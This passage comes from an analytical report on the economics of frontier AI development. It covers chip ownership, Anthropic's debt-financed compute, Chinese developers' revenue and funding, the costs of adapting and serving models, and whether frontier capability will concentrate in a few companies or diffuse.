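| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million | SpaceX |

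Together they had about 6 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very few of the chips they used, so a company can lead without the money to buy its own fleet if it can persuade others to buy one for it.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic has used borrowed money to finance computing capacity. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American infrastructure. Investors have since committed $34.5 billion in loans for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. A similar arrangement raised $15.2 billion for five data centres.

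Large suppliers made the loans safer for lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, must cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part, $24 billion, carries 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last. At 8.5%, interest on the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. A newcomer without a supplier like Broadcom would probably have to pay at least 8.5%, if anyone would lend to it on this scale.

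Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. This conclusion is based on a company whose revenue then rose more than fivefold in about five months. Loans for this compute have not been through a downturn, and lenders may be more cautious after the first default.

Amodei has described how a leading AI company could fail. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so a company must order capacity for revenue it doesn't yet have. In his example, reported by Fortune (2026), a company extrapolates its past growth and buys enough capacity for $1 trillion of yearly revenue, but earns $800 billion. He said nothing could save it from bankruptcy. A company that orders too little runs short of chips and has to rent them at a premium, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

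Leading AI companies will also run out of other companies' chips to rent. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and grow a third faster than the total, reaching about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The biggest cloud companies are already near the limit of what their operations can fund. Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

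On these numbers, perhaps five companies can afford to lead, and some of them only while investors expect rapid growth to continue.

### Following within a year

A company can stay within a year of the frontier for far less money. Voronoi puts total spending at $9.7 billion for Anthropic, compared with about $0.3 billion each for MiniMax and Z.ai. Those budgets are now out of date. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, twenty times as much as in all of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a summary of research by Rhodium Group.

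The same article puts the annualised AI revenue of seven Chinese developers at $10.7 billion, about a tenth of the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance accounted for about $4 billion of it and Alibaba for $2.4 billion. Both can also fund AI from their other businesses, though that money is shrinking. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

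The smaller companies depend on investors who expect far higher revenue. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives valuations of about 50 times annual revenue for Moonshot and 163 times for DeepSeek, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. State funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, and they may be willing to wait longer for returns than private investors.

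Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to earn back the money spent on it. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, 张's summary of an Epoch AI report, gives the example of GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.ai released on 26 August 2026. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling access to it. By 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter had fallen from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

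Chips are the other constraint. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, or 15% to 20% of the American level. China's share of computing capacity could be lower than its share of spending, because export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying the most efficient chips. DeepSeek copes partly by serving fewer customers itself, and 张 reports that it uses over 70% of its compute for training.

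In 2025, a developer could follow the leaders on a budget of several hundred million dollars a year, but it may soon need a few billion if the leaders keep quadrupling their compute. Large technology companies and a handful of well-funded start-ups can afford that. Few universities could, and an ordinary company would have little reason to train its own model because it can rent a better one.

### Adapting an open-weight model

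Adapting someone else's model costs so much less than training a frontier model that money is rarely the obstacle. The final training run for Thomson-1.0-Large cost under $450,000, and a narrow change like the one that produced Sky-T1 can cost a few hundred dollars. Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million in all, but a company with modest aims could skip most of the research. Thousands of organisations can afford a project somewhere between a few hundred dollars and $40 million.

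They cannot buy control over the next base model. Pilz and colleagues treat the release of weights as a separate way for abilities to spread, which avoids the cost of training entirely. It depends on developers with large budgets choosing to publish, and the Z.ai case shows why they might stop. Moonshot has tried a compromise. According to 张, the licence for its Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement if their group earns over $20 million a year. Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of the revenue from the large American cloud companies. A hospital or law firm that adapts the model for its own use would not owe anything under this rule, but a start-up that sells access to an adapted version might.

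It is not clear that Moonshot can enforce the licence, because courts have not settled whether anyone holds copyright in a model's weights.

### Running a model at scale

The cost of serving starts low and grows with the number of users. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on eight GB300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. At $4 an hour per chip, renting all eight costs about $280,000 a year, which a medium-sized company could pay. Hosts can enter the market easily, as 26 rivals did when they offered Z.ai's model within three weeks.

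OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks about half of its compute went to inference for around a billion users. Inference would then have cost roughly $8 billion, or $8 per user for the year. According to 张, only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid in 2025, so a company that wants an audience of this size needs billions of dollars to serve users who don't pay.

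Chinese developers face the same problem at lower prices. MiniMax's consumer apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom 1.77 million paid. Less than 5% of the apps' revenue remained after direct costs, compared with 69% for the company's services for developers and businesses. Hosts that sell only to paying businesses can therefore start small and grow with their revenue, which is impossible for a company training a frontier model.

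### Concentration or diffusion

Frontier development could concentrate in a few companies because the leaders have raised their budgets faster than anyone else, and each successful model brings in revenue that pays for more chips. The leaders also keep their methods private and can attract the researchers who invent new ones. Some design their own chips and use them before outsiders can. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the frontier market, and every other company devoted mainly to developing models earned less than $1 billion a year in late 2025.

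Kaplan's figure considerably strengthens the case for diffusion. About 10,000 GB300 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in five months, and they would cost about $625 million at the prices in the first section. Hundreds of companies and most governments could raise that much. backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements, which rely on inspectors being able to find every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that whether it does depends on how much compute it takes to produce the dangerous abilities. He guesses that a model at the level of Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the newest methods, and that a later version would take more. An outsider would also need access to those methods.

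The two cases predict different things, and some of them are already measurable.

| Observation | If concentration wins | If diffusion wins | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of open models on private tests | grows | stays short or shrinks | 8 to 10 months |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of world computing | keeps rising | levels off | 15–20% at the end of 2025 and rising |
| Revenue | stays with the leaders | moves to followers and hosts | Chinese developers earn a tenth as much as the two leaders, but Z.ai's revenue grew about 20-fold from January to August |
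| Compute needed for the best models | rises beyond followers' budgets | stays affordable | most 2026 Claude models took under 10²⁶ FLOP |

The second row is evidence for concentration and the fourth for diffusion. The first and third are less clear. A lag of under a year is short for companies with so much less money, though it has grown since DeepSeek released R1. Followers' revenue is small but rising quickly, and the comparison with Anthropic slightly overstates the leaders' advantage, because Anthropic records the full price as revenue when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of such sales.

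The outcome may also depend on the use. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful. Reading handwritten digits reached that ceiling in the early 2000s. On such tasks the performance effect stops helping the leader while the access effect continues, so followers catch up and compete on price. A company that sorts invoices may soon have dozens of suppliers to choose from. In trading, litigation or computer security, customers pay to do better than an opponent, so even a small lead can be worth a great deal. A bank defending its systems against attackers may still pay for whichever model is best that month.
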